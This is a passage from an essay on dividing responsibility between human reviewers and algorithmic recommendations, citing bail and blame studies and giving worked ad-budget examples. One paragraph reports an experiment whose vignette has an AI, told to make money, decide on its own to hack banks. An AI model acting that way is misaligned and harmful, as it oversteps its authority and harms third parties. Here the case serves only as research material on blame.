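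An organisation can give a reviewer the power to override recommendations but not the means to use it well. A reviewer who has to check 300 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. If the reviewer also can't see the model's inputs, their approval mostly serves to make them responsible for the decision.

The nearest human sometimes does have control. The Air France pilots had working controls, and other crews had coped with similar sensor failures. Poor training and design may have made the pilots' errors more likely without removing all their responsibility. Elish's argument is a good reason to investigate how much control a person had, but it doesn't show that they had none.

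Experiments on blame provide limited support for Elish. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about a person and an AI, one of whom told the other to make money. When the recipient of the instruction decided on its own initiative to hack banks, participants blamed the recipient more than the one who gave the instruction, whether the recipient was the human or the AI. Being closest to the harm seems to have mattered more than being human. But the recipient had a choice, so the result doesn't show whether people blame someone who had no control.

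Following an AI's advice doesn't shift much responsibility to the AI. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) asked people to divide responsibility between an adviser and someone who had followed the adviser's selfish advice. On a scale where higher scores meant more responsibility for the adviser, human advisers averaged 37.8 and AI advisers 35.7, so the person who followed an AI kept slightly more of the responsibility.

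Reviewers' sense of responsibility seems to depend on whether they have a real choice. In *Don't blame me* (2026), people overseeing a system had one, two, four or six possible actions. The number of actions affected how responsible they considered themselves, but there was no clear difference between two, four and six. Giving reviewers more than two options may therefore do little to change how responsible they feel.

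### Recommendations that protect the decision-maker

The prospect of blame can also change what people decide. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines this using about 131,000 Kentucky bail cases. Before June 2011, court officers could tell judges by phone whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. A new state law then recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The risk calculation didn't change, and judges could override the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

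When judges who already knew defendants' risk levels also received recommendations, lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%, relative to decisions for high-risk defendants. The recommendations gave these judges no new information about the defendants, which suggests that recommendations affect decisions through more than the predictions they contain.

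Part of this increase may have come from judges who had previously ignored the risk levels, because the new law also required judges to consider them. Albright estimates that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, the recommendation raised the rate of lenient decisions for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, or roughly 30% to 40% of the comparison rate of 16%. In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024) estimated the increase at 40%.

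Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made a visible mistake less damaging to the judge. In the earlier example, a judge who counted a bad release as four times as harmful as an unnecessary detention released anyone whose risk was at most 20%. If following an official recommendation makes a bad release count only three times as much as an unnecessary detention, the limit rises to 25%. A defendant with a 22% risk is now released, although the judge's estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

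The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because Albright didn't measure how much blame judges expected. Judges may have followed the recommendations because they came from the legislature, or because overriding them meant giving a reason. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people facing minor charges who had no risk factors. Judges could already see that these defendants were low-risk, so the increase is further evidence that they weren't simply learning about risk.

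The study also shows how much depends on who sets the cut-off. Kentucky scored defendants from 0 to 24 and recommended leniency for scores below 14, which covered about 90% of cases. Judges had previously been lenient in only 32% of cases, and Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 would have matched their existing practice. By setting it at 14, the legislature pushed for a much more lenient policy, so it shares responsibility for the results even though judges made each decision.

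### Whether oversight rules protect faulty systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require. Green argues that requiring a human reviewer can make matters worse, because it makes a faulty system look safe and so lets an agency adopt it without fixing it. If something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the reviewer.

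Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives could then reject the system before the agency adopts it. The AI Act's rules on reviewers fall short of this. They require training, authority and awareness of automation bias, but a reviewer with all three can still override the wrong cases.

The child-protection workers in Allegheny County are a counterexample to the strongest version of Green's claim, because their independent judgement limited the damage from faulty scores. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz and colleagues (2024) try to specify when oversight can succeed. A reviewer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, enough self-control to act on it, and suitable intentions. These conditions can help in designing a reviewer's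 job, but meeting them doesn't guarantee better decisions, so they can't replace the test Green asks for.

A requirement for evidence can also protect a bad existing process. If an agency must prove that a model with a human reviewer works, but never that its staff decide well alone, it may keep the staff-only process even when that process is worse. The agency should have to compare the two.

### Dividing responsibility by control

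An organisation can divide responsibility for an outcome according to what each person controlled, rather than automatically blaming the last person involved. It starts by estimating how much worse the decision turned out than the alternative would have. It then asks who chose the goal, who built the model, who set the threshold for a recommendation, and who had the information, time and authority to override it. It judges each person on what they knew or could easily have found out at the time. It asks the same questions whether the reviewer accepted or rejected the recommendation.

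#### A budget lost after accepting a recommendation

The shop in the advertising example earns €15 on each €40 sale before ad costs. A test has shown that half the people who buy after clicking an ad would have bought anyway. The head of marketing has seen the test but tells the ad platform to aim for €2 of recorded sales for every €1 spent. The platform recommends adding €8,000 to the month's budget, and a manager who hasn't seen the test accepts.

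The money buys 20,000 clicks at €0.40 each. They lead to 400 sales worth €16,000, exactly as the platform forecast. But only 200 of those sales are extra, and they earn the shop €3,000, so it loses €5,000.

On average, each recorded sale of €40 brings in only €7.50 of extra margin, so the shop needed at least €5.33 of recorded sales per €1 spent to break even. The manager could have prevented the whole loss by refusing, and the head of marketing could have prevented it by setting a better target, so working out who caused the loss doesn't show how to divide it.

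Responsibility is easier to assign by looking at who had control. The head of marketing chose the goal, set the target and knew about the test, so they bear most of the responsibility and should correct the target. The manager would bear more if they had also seen the test, or had accepted the recommendation without reading it. The platform had a conflict of interest because it earns more when the shop spends more, but its forecast was accurate. It would bear more responsibility if it had described all 400 sales as extra.

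This division doesn't determine who pays. The shop would normally still owe the platform for the clicks, and its chance of recovering any money would depend on their contract and on what the platform had claimed.

#### A budget lost after rejecting a recommendation

A few weeks after the shop corrects its target, the platform recommends cutting a weekend's ad budget from €6,000 to €1,000 because few people are buying. The manager rejects the cut because a promotion starts on Saturday and the platform has no data on it. On Friday evening, the pricing team cancels the promotion without telling the manager. The extra €5,000 of ads brings in only €1,000 of margin, so rejecting the recommendation costs the shop €4,000.

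Rejecting the recommendation was still a good decision at the time. Suppose nine out of ten planned promotions go ahead, and the extra ads would have brought in €7,000 with the promotion, €2,000 more than they cost. The expected gain from rejecting the recommendation was then 90% of €2,000 minus 10% of €4,000, or €1,400. Rejecting it made sense as long as the chance of the promotion going ahead was above two-thirds.

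| | Accepted recommendation | Rejected recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the goal? | Head of marketing | Head of marketing |
| Who built the model? | Platform | Platform, without data on promotions |
| Who set the threshold? | Head of marketing, too low | Head of marketing, correctly |
| Who had the crucial information? | Head of marketing | Pricing team |
| Who had the time and authority to override? | Manager | Manager, until the ads ran |
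| Who is mainly responsible? | Head of marketing | Pricing team, or whoever designed the process |

The pricing team is mainly responsible if it was supposed to tell marketing about cancellations. If nobody had given it that job, whoever designed the process is responsible. The manager would be responsible if they had ignored a message about the cancellation or rejected the recommendation on a hunch.

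If the shop punished the manager for rejecting one recommendation but not for accepting the other, the manager would learn to accept every recommendation. The shop would then give up an expected €1,400 each time a similar promotion came up, and nobody would be willing to question the next bad target.

The shop can fill in most of this table before it starts using a system. If only the manager can stop a bad recommendation, the shop should check that the manager will have the test results, the promotion calendar and enough time to use them. If not, the shop should provide what is missing or make someone else responsible for the decision.
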